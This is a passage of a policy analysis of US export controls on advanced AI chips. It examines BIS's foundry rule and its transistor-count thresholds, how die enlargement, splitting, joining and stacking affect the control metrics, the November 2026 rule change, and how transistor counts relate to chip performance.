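A limit that rises, falls back for a year and rises again makes no sense as policy, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) probably meant the limit of 35 billion transistors to apply in 2028 as well. BIS could have clarified this in February 2025, when it reprinted the whole of entry 3A090 to correct a table of licence requirements that had mistakenly left out 3A090.a, but it did not change the wording about 2027 and 2029.

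The reprint also kept a more serious error. One paragraph says that, without a statement from an approved designer, a foundry must presume a chip is controlled if the finished package is "below 30 billion transistors", which contradicts the rest of the rule. The explanation BIS published with the rule uses "exceeding" instead, which is clearly what BIS intended. A foundry's lawyers can work out the meaning, but BIS described the rule as a set of "bright-line" tests, so the text should state its main threshold correctly.

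### Why BIS chose node and count

BIS wanted metrics that a foundry could verify without relying on the customer. The process node meets that requirement because the foundry ran the process. The transistor count, in the agency's words, is "verifiable through communication between foundry and OSAT". The foundry knows the area of each die and the density of its process, and the OSAT, the company that packages the chip, knows how many dies go into it. Together they can calculate the package's total without asking the designer.

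There are also far fewer foundries than designers. The Bureau of Industry and Security observed that only a small number can make chips that meet the 3A090.a thresholds, so placing the duty on them limits how many companies it has to supervise. A foundry that has spent billions on its factories has much more to lose from a false attestation than a shell company that can disappear after one order.

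Some companies on the OSAT list are less able to count transistors. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents nearly all of the US chip industry by revenue, pointed out that only the company that packages the chips can confirm a package's transistor count, which excludes companies that only test chips. The definition of an OSAT covers assembly, packaging and testing together, but a company can apply for the list if it has done any one of them. In its *Comments of the Semiconductor Industry Association on the Interim Final Rule* (2025), SIA asked BIS to limit eligibility to companies that package or assemble chips.

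A more basic problem is that a verifiable number may not be the relevant one. BIS argued that a package below the limit is "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. But if NVIDIA split the A100's circuits among three smaller chips, as in the earlier example, each would be covered by 3A090.a despite having only about 18 billion transistors. Such a chip would still legally need a licence for China, but a foundry that counted its transistors would no longer have to presume that it needed one.

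### The legal count is a limit on area

The rule doesn't require anyone to count transistors one by one. It defines the "approximated transistor count" of a die as

approximated count = transistor density of the process × area of the die

and defines that density as the number of transistors that "can be fabricated per square millimeter" on the process node. The calculation uses no information about the circuits on the die. Two dies of the same size from the same process have the same legal count, even if one of them is half empty.

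For any given process, the 30 billion transistor limit is therefore a limit on die area, equal to 30 billion divided by the transistor density. The table uses published peak densities for TSMC's dense cells, calculated with Bohr's formula. For 2 nm, it uses the lower of the two estimates discussed earlier.

| TSMC process | Peak density (MTr/mm²) | Area at 30 billion (mm²) | Area at 35 billion (mm²) | Area at 40 billion (mm²) |
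|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 29 | 1,034 | 1,207 | 1,379 |
| 7 nm | 90.6 | 331 | 386 | 442 |
| 5 nm | 137.6 | 218 | 254 | 291 |
| 3 nm (N3E) | 215 | 140 | 163 | 186 |
| 2 nm | 236 | 127 | 148 | 169 |

A single 16 nm die can't reach the limit, because the largest one that a lithography machine can print, at about 858 mm², counts as 25 billion transistors under the rule. At 5 nm, a die a quarter of that size reaches the limit. The formula uses density only to lower the area limit for newer processes, which makes sense if they can do more arithmetic per square millimetre.

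The limit also becomes more restrictive for chips not made for AI. Apple's A14 phone processor, at 88 mm² on the 5 nm process, has a legal count of 12 billion transistors. A 100 mm² phone processor on the 2 nm process would have a legal count of about 24 billion, or 31 billion if TechInsights' higher density estimate is right. Phone processors don't use HBM, and their growing transistor counts may be why BIS planned higher limits for packages without it.

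### Estimated and actual counts

The area method overstates the count for most large processors, as it did for the H100. For the A100, multiplying 826 mm² by 90.6 million transistors per mm² gives a legal count of about 75 billion, 38% above the actual 54.2 billion.

BIS acknowledges in the rule that the estimate "may be significantly higher than the true transistor count", and treats it as a quick way to clear a chip. If even this high estimate is below the limit, the foundry doesn't need a more precise one. In borderline cases, the foundry or OSAT may use standard design-checking software to estimate the number of transistors from the layout file.

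The second method lets larger chips pass. A 7 nm chip with the A100's actual density would reach 30 billion transistors only at a die area of 457 mm². Any such chip between 331 and 457 mm² therefore fails if judged by area but passes if the foundry counts the transistors in its file. At 5 nm, with the H100's actual density, the range is 218 to 305 mm². A designer whose chip falls in either range has a strong reason to let the foundry examine the file. This incentive may overcome the contractual obstacles that BIS described. Counting transistors is also much easier than estimating speed.

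The estimate can also be too low. Memory arrays on TSMC's 7 nm process hold about 150 million transistors per mm², compared with 90.6 million for its dense logic. Suppose a 300 mm² die had such arrays on 60% of its area and logic at the A100's average density on the rest. Its count under the rule would be 27 billion, which is below the limit, but it would contain about 35 billion transistors. A chip with so much memory has less room for arithmetic, so the error might do little harm. But a low estimate based on logic density is still less reliable than the rule implies.

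### Which density?

The rule doesn't say which cells determine the density of a process. A foundry could use its fastest cells, its densest cells or its memory cells, or an average over some mixture of logic and memory. For TSMC's 5 nm process, published figures lead to very different limits:

| Basis of the density figure | Density (MTr/mm²) | Die area at 30 billion (mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| High-performance cells, by Bohr's formula | 92.3 | 325 |
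| High-density cells, by Bohr's formula | 137.6 | 218 |
| Analysts' earlier estimate for the process | 171 | 175 |
| Memory cell without its surrounding circuits | 286 | 105 |

The phrase "can be fabricated" suggests the highest density the process can reach. Taken literally, that would be the density of memory cells, and a 5 nm die of only 105 mm² would reach the limit. No real processor consists entirely of memory cells, so this reading would defeat the purpose of a quick check. A foundry could instead argue that a chip built only from fast cells should have the density of fast cells, which would make its count under the rule one third lower than the dense-cell figure.

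A foundry has a commercial interest in using the lower density figure, because it clears more of its customers' orders. BIS could remove the ambiguity by naming a formula, or by requiring each foundry to register one density per process and use it for every customer. Its definition of DRAM density is more precise, since it specifies both the capacity and the area to use. An OSAT also has to get the density from the foundry, because it didn't develop the process.

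### The industry's objections

SIA sent BIS its comments on the rule in March 2025. The April 2026 amendment changed only the designer deadline and didn't address any of the comments. Neither BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of the rule's changes mentions the exemptions SIA requested. The best available guide to each request is therefore what the existing text implies about it.

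One of SIA's requests was that BIS expressly exclude dummy transistors, which designers add so that printing, etching and polishing affect every part of the wafer evenly. Dummies make no difference to the area method, which ignores what is on the die, but they could decide a borderline case. In such cases the rule tells foundries to estimate the number of "both active and passive" transistors, and doesn't define either term. The text seems to include dummies, since they are the most natural example of a passive transistor. The effect could be large. On TSMC's 5 nm process, including the always-off gates raises the count for a NAND cell from four to six. SIA has the better argument here, because the limit is supposed to indicate computing capability and dummies contribute none.

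SIA also asked for a complete exemption for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, arguing that nobody is likely to train AI models on them. It was willing to restrict the exemption to chips without HBM or an equivalent, such as a fast connection between dies. The figure is reasonable, because a legal count of 10 billion on a 5 nm process corresponds to a die of about 73 mm². Even with the H100's performance density, that die would have a TPP of only about 1,400, below the 1,600 at which 3A090 begins.

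In 2025 the exemption would mainly have saved paperwork, because a chip this small could easily pass the 30-billion-transistor test. It would matter more now that many designers can no longer use that test. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) describes a threat to the supply of phone, television and car chips made on decade-old processes.

Designers often make prototypes on a "multi-project wafer", on which a foundry produces small batches of several companies' chips to spread the cost. Each customer typically gets a few hundred dies per design, usually unpackaged, so the foundry can't attest to the transistor count of a finished package. SIA proposed an exemption, or letting the foundry attest that the chip itself has fewer than 30 billion transistors. As a fallback, it suggested exempting up to 600 bare dies or ten wafers for each end user in a production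 run.

SIA argued that the risk was low partly because the transistor count of each die is fixed once the foundry has cut the wafer. That doesn't answer BIS's concern that someone could later put several dies in one package. The small volume is a better argument. Six hundred 5 nm dies at the 30 billion limit, with the H100's performance density, would have a combined TPP of about 2.5 million, equal to roughly 160 H100s and about a fifth of the threshold in the data-centre rule. Repeated orders could add up, so BIS would also need an annual limit. The ten-wafer alternative is much looser, because ten wafers filled with a single design of this size would yield more than 2,500 dies.

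SIA requested a similar exemption for test chips that a foundry makes to check its own processes. The foundry may send these chips to an OSAT for packaging, but they come back to the foundry and no customer receives them. The exemption would carry little risk as long as the OSAT returned every chip.

The last of these objections is that the approved OSAT has to describe the final package before it exists. When the designer is neither approved nor authorised, a foundry needs the OSAT's attestation before it can send the wafers to be packaged. The OSAT can therefore only go by the planned design, and even for that it needs technical details from the foundry.

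SIA's solution was to let foundries ship to approved OSATs without an attestation. This would only postpone the check, because the presumption also applies to the OSAT when it exports the finished chips. By then the OSAT could count the dies it had put in the package. But the wafers would already have left the foundry, so the control would depend on a single company's honesty for longer. BIS vets the companies on its OSAT list for this kind of reliability, which makes the risk easier to accept.

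## Can a larger die or more dies defeat each measure?

For any given process, the foundry rule's limit of 30 billion transistors is a limit on silicon area, and a designer can change a product's area without a better factory. The designer can enlarge the die, put several dies in one package, split a design into several smaller chips, or stack dies. Any of these changes could make a measure misleading, because the figure may rise without any improvement in what the regulator cares about, or fall below a limit while the capability remains.

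Transistor count and TPP are totals, so adding working silicon raises them, and splitting a design across several dies divides them among the dies. Transistor density and performance density are ratios, so doubling a design leaves them unchanged, but adding unused area lowers them. None of these changes affects the process node.

A scaled-down A100 shows the sizes of these effects. A 300 mm² die on TSMC's 7 nm process with the A100's average transistor density and arithmetic rate per square millimetre would hold 19.7 billion transistors and have a TPP of 1,813. The "legal count" in the table is the foundry rule's estimate, which here is the die area multiplied by the process's peak density of 90.6 MTr/mm². The figures exclude the extra circuits that dies need to communicate with each other.

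| Product | Node | Transistors (billions) | Legal count (billions) | Achieved density (MTr/mm²) | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 300 mm² die | 7 nm | 19.7 | 27.2 | 65.6 | 1,813 | 6.04 |
| Die enlarged to 600 mm² with more of the same circuits | 7 nm | 39.4 | 54.4 | 65.6 | 3,626 | 6.04 |
| Die enlarged to 600 mm² with empty silicon | 7 nm | 19.7 | 54.4 | 32.8 | 1,813 | 3.02 |
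| Two original dies side by side in one package | 7 nm | 39.4 | 54.4 | 65.6 | 3,626 | 6.04 |
| Each half of the original, sold as a separate chip | 7 nm | 9.8 | 13.6 | 65.6 | 907 | 6.04 |
| Two original dies stacked in one package | 7 nm | 39.4 | 54.4 | 65.6 | up to 3,626 | 6.04 |

The original die already falls in the stricter tier of 3A090 because its TPP is above 1,600 and its performance density is above 5.92, but its legal transistor count is below 30 billion.

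### Enlarging a die

Adding more of the same circuits raises transistor count and TPP in proportion to die area. The lithography machine limits a die to about 858 mm². At that size, this design would have 56 billion transistors and a TPP of 5,185. The size limit doesn't apply to Cerebras's wafer-scale WSE-3. At the peak density of TSMC's 5 nm process, its legal transistor count would be about 6.4 trillion, more than 200 times the legal limit, even though phone processors used that process in 2020.

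Doubling the die's area with empty silicon leaves the true transistor count and the TPP unchanged, but it doubles the legal count because the area method ignores what is on the die. Achieved density falls to 32.8 MTr/mm². An analyst who judged the factory by that figure would place TSMC's 7 nm process barely above its 16 nm process, which has a peak density of 29 MTr/mm². To judge a factory, a regulator therefore needs the density of the cells, which doesn't depend on how much of the die the designer fills.

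### Joining dies

Huawei's Ascend 910C joins two dies of the type in its Ascend 910B. If one die has density *d* and area *A*, the two products compare as follows:

910B: count = *dA*, density = *dA* ÷ *A* = *d*

910C: count = 2*dA*, density = 2*dA* ÷ 2*A* = *d*

The count roughly doubles, while the density and the node stay the same. Anyone tracking Chinese chipmaking by transistor count would see a large advance between the two products, even though the dies are no more advanced.

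The B200's higher count came partly from greater density, but for the 910C practically the whole increase came from the second die.

The doubled package also does more computing, though. Its TPP is the sum over both dies, and a buyer who wants to train a model gets nearly the benefit of two chips in the space of one. The higher count is an error only if the regulator is judging manufacturing. The foundry rule uses the count as a proxy for what a chip can do, so the count should double. A density limit would treat the 910B and the 910C as equivalent, which would be a worse mistake in a rule about chips.

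Counting the package as one processor is also reasonable because designers can connect its dies so closely. The link inside the B200 is about 17 times as fast as the A100's links to other chips. But neither transistor count nor TPP includes link speed, so two poorly connected dies score as highly as two with an excellent connection, even though the poorly connected pair would spend more time waiting for data.

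Joining dies well also takes manufacturing skill, so the 910C provides some evidence about Chinese packaging. The combined transistor count of its two dies is a crude measure of that skill. The connection density that Wong and his co-authors proposed in 2020 would measure it more directly.

AMD's MI455X is harder to describe with a single density because it mixes 2 nm and 3 nm dies. If, for illustration, the 2 nm dies averaged 180 MTr/mm² and the 3 nm dies 100, a package with equal areas of each would average 140. With twice as much 3 nm silicon as 2 nm silicon, it would average 127, although neither process had changed. Some of the dies are also stacked. If half the silicon in the equal-area package sat on top of the other half, dividing its transistors by the area it occupies would give 280. Although all three figures are calculated correctly, none is the density of a process that TSMC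 runs.

The legal count doesn't have this difficulty, because it uses the density of each die's own process. Adding up the dies' transistors is also essential for a package like this one. The MI455X has 320 billion transistors, an average of 26.7 billion for each of its 12 logic dies. An average die would fall under a limit of 30 billion per die, even though the whole package has more than ten times that many. (The area method would probably put the average die over the limit, since it overstates the count of most large processors.) In practice TSMC doesn't need the count, because AMD is on the list of approved designers and can state the chip's TPP.

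### Splitting a design and assembling it later

Each half of the 300 mm² die has a TPP of 907, below the floor of 1,600, so neither tier of 3A090 applies, although the performance density is still 6.04. Together the halves can do as much arithmetic as the original die.

More powerful designs must be split into more chips to fall below the floor. An H100 would have to become ten chips, each with a TPP of 1,583 on 81 mm². Each would have a legal transistor count of only about 11 billion, so the foundry rule's limit would not stop them either, because a limit on a total applies to whatever unit the regulator has chosen to count. The main protection against splitting is that chips on separate boards communicate more slowly.

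Packaging can remove most of that penalty. A buyer could order small dies and have them joined in one package later, which would restore the fast links. Each 300 mm² die has a legal count of 27.2 billion transistors, below the limit. Four of them in one package would have a legal count of 109 billion and a TPP of 7,252, well over the 4,800 at which the stricter tier applies regardless of performance density.

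The two Ascend processors show why a foundry that knows a die's transistor count may not know the finished product's. The same type of die can go into a 910B by itself or into a 910C with a second one. The number of dies per package can be decided after the wafer has left the foundry.

The January 2025 rule addresses this by applying its limit to what the Bureau of Industry and Security calls the "final, packaged item". The four-die product therefore counts as 109 billion transistors, even if each die is under the limit on its own.

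The total for a package is only as accurate as the information given to the OSAT that adds it up. If the package holds dies from two foundries, the OSAT depends on both for density figures. If one foundry reports the density of its fast cells and the other reports the density of its dense cells, the total mixes two methods.

A more serious weakness is that the OSAT's advance attestation does not cover where spare dies go after the wafers leave the foundry. BIS could require the foundry and the OSAT, which have the figures between them, to compare the number of dies with the number of packages. A 300 mm wafer holds about 197 dies of 300 mm². If three quarters of them work, the wafer should yield about 148 single-die packages. If only 74 packages come back, either an unusual number of dies failed or each package contains two.

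The quarterly reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires from foundries don't fill this gap, because they cover chips for authorised designers and not packages that qualify by having a low transistor count. BIS would therefore find it hard to notice that one customer had accumulated tens of thousands of packages just under the limit.

The count also covers only one package, so ten packages on one circuit board are ten items with separate counts. By contrast, BIS's data-centre rule adds up TPP across a whole site, which covers large collections of chips wherever their dies came from. An attestation from TSMC's packaging partners does not help with SMIC dies, which Chinese firms can package in China.

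### Stacking dies

Two stacked dies have the same totals as two dies side by side, but they occupy 300 mm² instead of 600. Dividing by this footprint gives a transistor density of 131 MTr/mm² and a performance density of 12.1, twice the figures for a single die. TSMC's 5 nm process has a peak density of 137.6 MTr/mm², so a stack of two 7 nm dies would look almost like 5 nm technology if density were calculated from the footprint.

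US rules avoid this for logic chips because neither transistor density, as the rules define it, nor performance density is calculated from the footprint. The DRAM limits do use the footprint, which suits BIS's aim of covering stacked memory. For logic, a footprint measure would make stacked dies from an old process look as if they came from a new one.

Peak TPP probably overstates the performance of a stack of two processor dies. The lower die is harder to cool, so the pair may have to run more slowly than the same dies would side by side. The table therefore gives 3,626 as an upper bound. If the manufacturer advertised a lower peak rate for the stack, the stack's TPP would also be lower, because BIS uses the highest rate the manufacturer claims.

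A stack may also combine a processor die with one that does no arithmetic, such as a base die for wiring, memory and connections. If the base die is a logic die with non-planar transistors, its whole area counts. Placing the original 300 mm² processor on a base of the same size would halve its performance density to 3.02. A designer might choose this arrangement purely for engineering reasons, but the calculated density would be the same if the base were only padding.

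### What it costs to dilute performance density

Performance density is the only one of the five measures under which adding area can take a chip out of the controls. The die enlarged with empty silicon has the same TPP as the original, but its performance density of 3.02 puts it outside both tiers. Adding cheap planar silicon would not have this effect, because it doesn't count towards the applicable area.

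The maker therefore has to pay for modern silicon. To fall below 3.2, the limit that matters for a chip of this TPP, the die would need an area of at least 567 mm². A common approximation for the number of dies on a wafer of radius *r* is

dies per wafer ≈ π*r*² ÷ *A* − 2π*r* ÷ √(2*A*)

where the second term allows for incomplete dies around the edge. It gives 197 dies at 300 mm² and about 97 at 567 mm², so the silicon for each chip costs twice as much. The cost of defects doesn't rise in the same way, because a flaw in an empty region does no harm. A buyer trying to match one A100 would need three of the enlarged chips, with about 1,700 mm² of silicon between them instead of 826.

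Faster chips need much more die area to escape the controls. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs about 750 mm² to leave both tiers, which still fits on one die. At 2,400, another paragraph of 3A090 applies a lower density limit of 1.6, which raises the required area to 1,500 mm², more than any single conventional die can provide. At a TPP of 4,800 or above, extra area makes no difference.

But the added area doesn't have to be empty, which weakens the argument that dilution is pure waste. If the additional 267 mm² were filled with on-chip memory, it would hold roughly 830 megabytes at the density of memory arrays on TSMC's 7 nm process. TPP would not change and performance density would fall, but the chip could well run real models faster because it would fetch less data from external memory.

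The foundry rule happens to work against dilution. Enlarging the die to 567 mm² raises its legal transistor count from 27.2 billion to 51 billion, so a chip that leaves 3A090 by growing exceeds the transistor limit. The same is true of any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 made on TSMC's 7 nm process or a later one. Such a chip needs more than 500 mm² to leave both 3A090 tiers, and 500 mm² contains 30 billion transistors at a density of 60 MTr/mm², which all these processes exceed. TSMC's 16 nm process is less dense, so a chip made on it could pass both tests.

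In borderline cases, however, the rule lets the foundry count the transistors in the layout file. That count would ignore empty silicon, so the enlarged chip would stay at about 20 billion. If memory filled the space, the count would be about 60 billion. The two rules together are a better defence than either alone, though nothing suggests that BIS intended this. The defence also applies only where the foundry has to rely on a count, which has happened less often since November 2026.

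### The November 2026 change

On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the routes based on transistor count to many of the designers for whom it had created them. BIS's summary of the rule describes fewer ways to overcome the presumption for designers in destinations that face a licence requirement for advanced chips. Morrison Foerster add that where a designer's ultimate parent is headquartered also matters.

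According to the Korean journalist 이, an attestation from the foundry or an approved OSAT no longer counts if the designer or its ultimate parent is in one of three US country groups (covering national-security concerns, missile technology and arms embargoes) or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. These designers can overcome the presumption only through approved or authorised status.

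That status is out of reach for some of them. The January 2025 criteria bar companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country from approval as well as from authorised status, and designers from the five added countries can be approved but not authorised. Together with the November 2026 change, these criteria give the following position:

| Designer and ultimate parent headquartered in | Can the designer's own statement of TPP overcome the presumption? | Can a low transistor count? |
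|---|---|---|
| Taiwan or a country in the two low-risk groups | Yes, if approved or authorised | Yes |
| Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil | Only if approved | No |
| China or another arms-embargoed country | No | No |

A Chinese designer therefore cannot overcome the presumption, however small its chip is. The foundry can still apply for a licence, and it may not need one for every shipment, because the same rule removed the worldwide licence requirement for 3A090.a chips. The presumption now matters mainly for shipments to the listed destinations and to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries.

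Approval may be difficult even for an ordinary company in one of the five added countries. In 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security described applicants as designers planning to produce a chip that falls under 3A090.a. The eligibility clause is broader and includes any company that has designed chips or credibly plans to. A Malaysian designer of car chips would have to rely on that clause, then pass a review that considers its history of buying advanced chips. A refusal wouldn't prevent it from receiving licences.

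In its summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains the change by citing "critical oversight" over companies that use advanced factories in third countries. 이 describes a more specific worry, that Chinese investors would set up front companies in Southeast Asia, keep each chip's transistor count below the limit and order AI chips from Korean or Taiwanese foundries. The four-die example shows that this kind of splitting is arithmetically possible, but neither source documents a case.

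The change affects only chips below the limit. A die like the A100's, with a legal count of 75 billion transistors, could never have used these routes. In January 2025, BIS thought a package with fewer than 30 billion transistors was very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip. Either it has become less confident of that, or it now wants to review even the unlikely cases.

The change also reverses the reasoning of the original rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had excluded companies from arms-embargoed countries from its lists because they might face "significant pressure to provide inaccurate information" to foundries. A transistor count was useful for these companies because the foundry could work it out without relying on their word. The count now remains available mostly to designers in countries that BIS trusts more. It may matter to small firms there after 31 December 2026,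 the deadline for designers to apply for approval (BIS, 2026). A Taiwanese or Korean designer that misses the deadline loses authorised status, but its foundry can still clear a small chip by counting its transistors.

Checking a customer's identity has an advantage over measuring its chips here. A customer that intends to split a design can submit an accurate transistor count for every package, and no improvement in the density figure would expose the plan. Asking who controls the customer addresses that intention directly. It also covers designs that nobody has thought of yet, whereas a numerical limit gives companies a reason to design just below it.

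But a foundry can measure a die much more reliably than it can establish who owns a customer. It has to rely on company records and the customer's own answers, and both can be false. The new test is based on location and ultimate parent, so it could miss an independently owned company in an unlisted country that is secretly buying for someone else. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires foreign foundries to investigate direct and indirect ownership or control, which should catch some front companies. It is less clear how a foundry would discover a hidden customer with no ownership link.

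BIS could keep measurement as a check on the designers it trusts. When an approved or authorised designer states a TPP, the foundry knows the die area and can calculate the performance density. A claimed TPP of 1,500 on a 600 mm² die from a 5 nm process would mean a performance density of 2.5, compared with 19.4 for the H100 on a closely related process. A large on-chip memory or another innocent reason could explain the low figure, but the foundry would have good reason to ask for an explanation before shipping.

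## How well do transistor measures predict AI performance?

A foundry that checks a chip's claimed TPP against its die size has to assume how much arithmetic a given area of silicon can do. The foundry rule's limit of 30 billion transistors depends on a similar assumption about how much arithmetic a given number of transistors can do. Dividing a chip's TPP by its transistor count tests that assumption.

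For each chip, the table uses a number format that gives the highest TPP. The last column repeats the calculation for 16-bit numbers only. All rates exclude speedups from sparsity.

| Chip | Transistors (billions) | Format and rate (trillion operations a second) | TPP | TPP per billion transistors | Same ratio at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 (2017) | 21.1 | 16-bit, 125 | 2,000 | 95 | 95 |
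| NVIDIA A100 (2020) | 54.2 | 16-bit, 312 | 4,992 | 92 | 92 |
| NVIDIA H100 (2022) | 80 | 16-bit, 989.5 | 15,832 | 198 | 198 |
| NVIDIA H20 (2024) | 80 | 8-bit, 296 | 2,368 | 30 | 30 |
| NVIDIA B200 (2024) | 208 | 16-bit, 2,250 | 36,000 | 173 | 173 |
| NVIDIA B300 (2025) | 208 | 4-bit, 14,000 | 56,000 | 269 | 173 |
| NVIDIA Rubin (2026) | 336 | 8-bit, 17,500 | 140,000 | 417 | 190 |
| Groq 3 (2026) | 98 | 8-bit, 1,200 | 9,600 | 98 | Not available |
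| Huawei Ascend 910C | At most about 113 | 16-bit, about 750 | About 12,000 | At least about 106 | At least about 106 |

NVIDIA advertises up to 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second for Rubin, but Tom's Hardware lists that rate as "with sparsity". The table therefore uses Rubin's lower training rates, which give the same TPP at 8 bits as at 4. The B300's transistor count is calculated from Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*, which puts Rubin's count about 62% higher.

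The Huawei figures are estimates. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) puts the processing power of NVIDIA's H200 about 32% above that of the Ascend 910C, which implies a TPP of about 12,000 for the Huawei chip. If its two dies were the largest printable size and matched the A100's density, they would hold 113 billion transistors, giving a ratio of 106 TPP per billion transistors. Huawei's dies are probably smaller, so the true ratio is probably higher.

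From the V100 to Rubin, transistor count rose 16-fold and TPP rose 70-fold. TPP per transistor hardly changed between the V100 and the A100, doubled with the H100, and has since doubled again. The second doubling came entirely from faster arithmetic on numbers shorter than 16 bits. For 16-bit arithmetic, NVIDIA's flagship chips have stayed between 173 and 198 TPP per billion transistors since 2022.

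### The H20 and the H100

NVIDIA designed the H20 for China after BIS tightened its export control thresholds in 2023. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) reports that the H20 uses the H100's die. The two chips therefore have the same transistor count, density and process node, but the H20's total processing performance (TPP) is 15% of the H100's.

Part of the reduction came from switching off processing blocks. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* reports that the H20 has 78 active blocks, against 132 in the fastest H100. Switching off those blocks alone would have left a TPP of about 9,400. The H20's TPP is 2,368, so each active block does only about a quarter as much matrix arithmetic as one in an H100. In Geekbench, a test of more general computing, the H20 scored only about 29% below the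 132-block H100. NVIDIA therefore seems to have mainly limited the arithmetic that TPP measures.

Neither tier of 3A090 covered the H20, because its TPP is below 2,400 and its performance density is 2.9, just under the limit of 3.2. A regulator looking at the silicon could not have told it from an H100.

Chipmakers routinely switch off parts of a die. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that large dies tend to contain manufacturing defects, so designers include spare circuits and disable whichever circuits are faulty.

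Density can be just as misleading. According to FPSBench's *GPU Comparison*, the die in NVIDIA's L20, another chip for China, has 76.3 billion transistors on 609 mm². That is 125 MTr/mm², 27% denser than the H100. Del Sozzo and colleagues list the L20 among the chips NVIDIA could export under the 2025 thresholds, which limit a die of that size to a TPP below about 1,950, less than an eighth of the H100's.

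TPP also leaves out memory capacity and bandwidth. The H20, a chip NVIDIA designed for China, has 96 gigabytes of memory that delivers 4 terabytes a second, more on both counts than the original H100. While NVIDIA was preparing the chip, SemiAnalysis reported that it was over 20% faster than the H100 at running large language models. The H20 is much weaker for training but can be better for answering users' questions.

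### What else determines performance

A transistor can do much more arithmetic when the numbers are shorter. A multiplier's circuitry grows roughly with the square of the number of bits it handles, so halving the length can more than double the number of multipliers that fit in the same area. Chips have usually only doubled their speed with each halving, but the B300 more than triples it between 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues give it 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second and 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations, about 3.1 times as many.

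The B300 has the same number of transistors as the B200 but a 56% higher TPP. NVIDIA cut back its circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, and Del Sozzo and colleagues presume that it used those transistors for other number formats. AMD chose differently for its MI355X, also from 2025, which is 63 times as fast as the B300 at 64 bits, about a seventh as fast at 32 bits, and 1.12 times as fast at 16 bits.

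The choice of format also affects policy estimates. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300 has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20 and 3.54 times that of the H200. Those figures use the 4-bit rate, and with the 8-bit rate the ratios fall to 15.2 and 2.3. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that without chip exports or smuggling the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026, depending on whether it counted NVIDIA's newest chips at 8 or 4 bits. IFP preferred 8 bits for its main comparison because, in late 2025, AI companies were not yet known to train large models with 4-bit arithmetic.

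Dedicated matrix units also make chips faster. A processor has to fetch and decode each instruction and collect the numbers it needs, which uses energy whatever the instruction does. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024), by NVIDIA's chief scientist, puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on an old 45 nm process. That is twenty times the 1.5 picojoules needed for the arithmetic in a 16-bit multiply-and-add. A matrix instruction performs many multiplications at once, which cuts the overhead to 22% of the arithmetic energy. NVIDIA introduced matrix units with the V100, in which each unit could complete 64 multiply-accumulate steps per clock cycle.

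Improvements to the matrix units explain much of the difference between the A100 and the H100. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast* attributes a speedup of about 20% to additional processing blocks and 30% to a higher clock speed, while each matrix unit did twice as much per cycle. Together, these multiply to a 3.1-fold gain, close to the actual 3.2-fold gain in 16-bit performance, while the transistor count rose only 1.5-fold.

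A chip's clock speed depends partly on how much power and cooling it gets. NVIDIA made the B100, a sister chip of the B200, to fit server designs built for the H100. SemiAnalysis gives the B100 1,750 trillion 16-bit operations per second at 700 watts, 22% below the B200, because it had to run at lower power and clock speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that advertised rates also assume a boost clock that a chip can sustain only for a limited time.

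Designers also have to divide the die between arithmetic, memory and connections. The survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) explains that more on-chip memory reduces slow, energy-intensive traffic to outside memory but takes up area. Groq 3, a chip for running models in NVIDIA's Rubin platform, is an extreme case. Wccftech reports that it has 500 megabytes of on-chip memory. At six transistors per bit, the memory cells alone account for 24 billion of its 98 billion transistors. These cells add nothing to TPP, but they deliver data at 150 terabytes a second, almost 19 times the B200's rate from HBM.

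Fast memory matters most when a language model writes its answer. The model produces one small piece of text at a time, and the chip has to read the model's stored values again for each piece. The arithmetic units often wait for this data, so making them faster helps little. Memory speed matters less when the model reads a user's question, because the chip can process the whole text at once and reuse each stored value many times. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 1.43 years across 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025, while memory bandwidth doubled about every 3.4 years.

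Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, searched for chip designs that stay within the US limits but run language models well. Their best designs were 4% faster than a restricted chip at reading a prompt and 27% faster at producing an answer. They also found that performance was far more predictable when a chip's architecture was limited as well as its theoretical arithmetic speed. The range of performance among designs that met the combined limits was up to 42 times narrower than among designs that met only the arithmetic speed limit.

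Software can partly make up for slow links between chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used a few thousand H800 chips and reorganised the work to compensate for their slower links.

### How much of the gain came from transistors?

In 2019, two Princeton engineers tried to separate better design from better manufacturing. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, collected data sheets for 1,612 general-purpose processors and 1,001 GPUs. Because makers of specialised chips often don't publish transistor counts, they fitted a formula that estimates the count from die area and node name:

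transistors = 4.99 billion × (area ÷ node²)^0.877

Area is in square millimetres and the node is in nanometres. The exponent is below 1 because designers find it harder to fill a large chip. Fuchs and Wentzlaff then combined the count with transistor speed and power limits to estimate what each chip should achieve from its physical resources alone. They divided the actual improvement by this estimate and attributed the resulting ratio to design.

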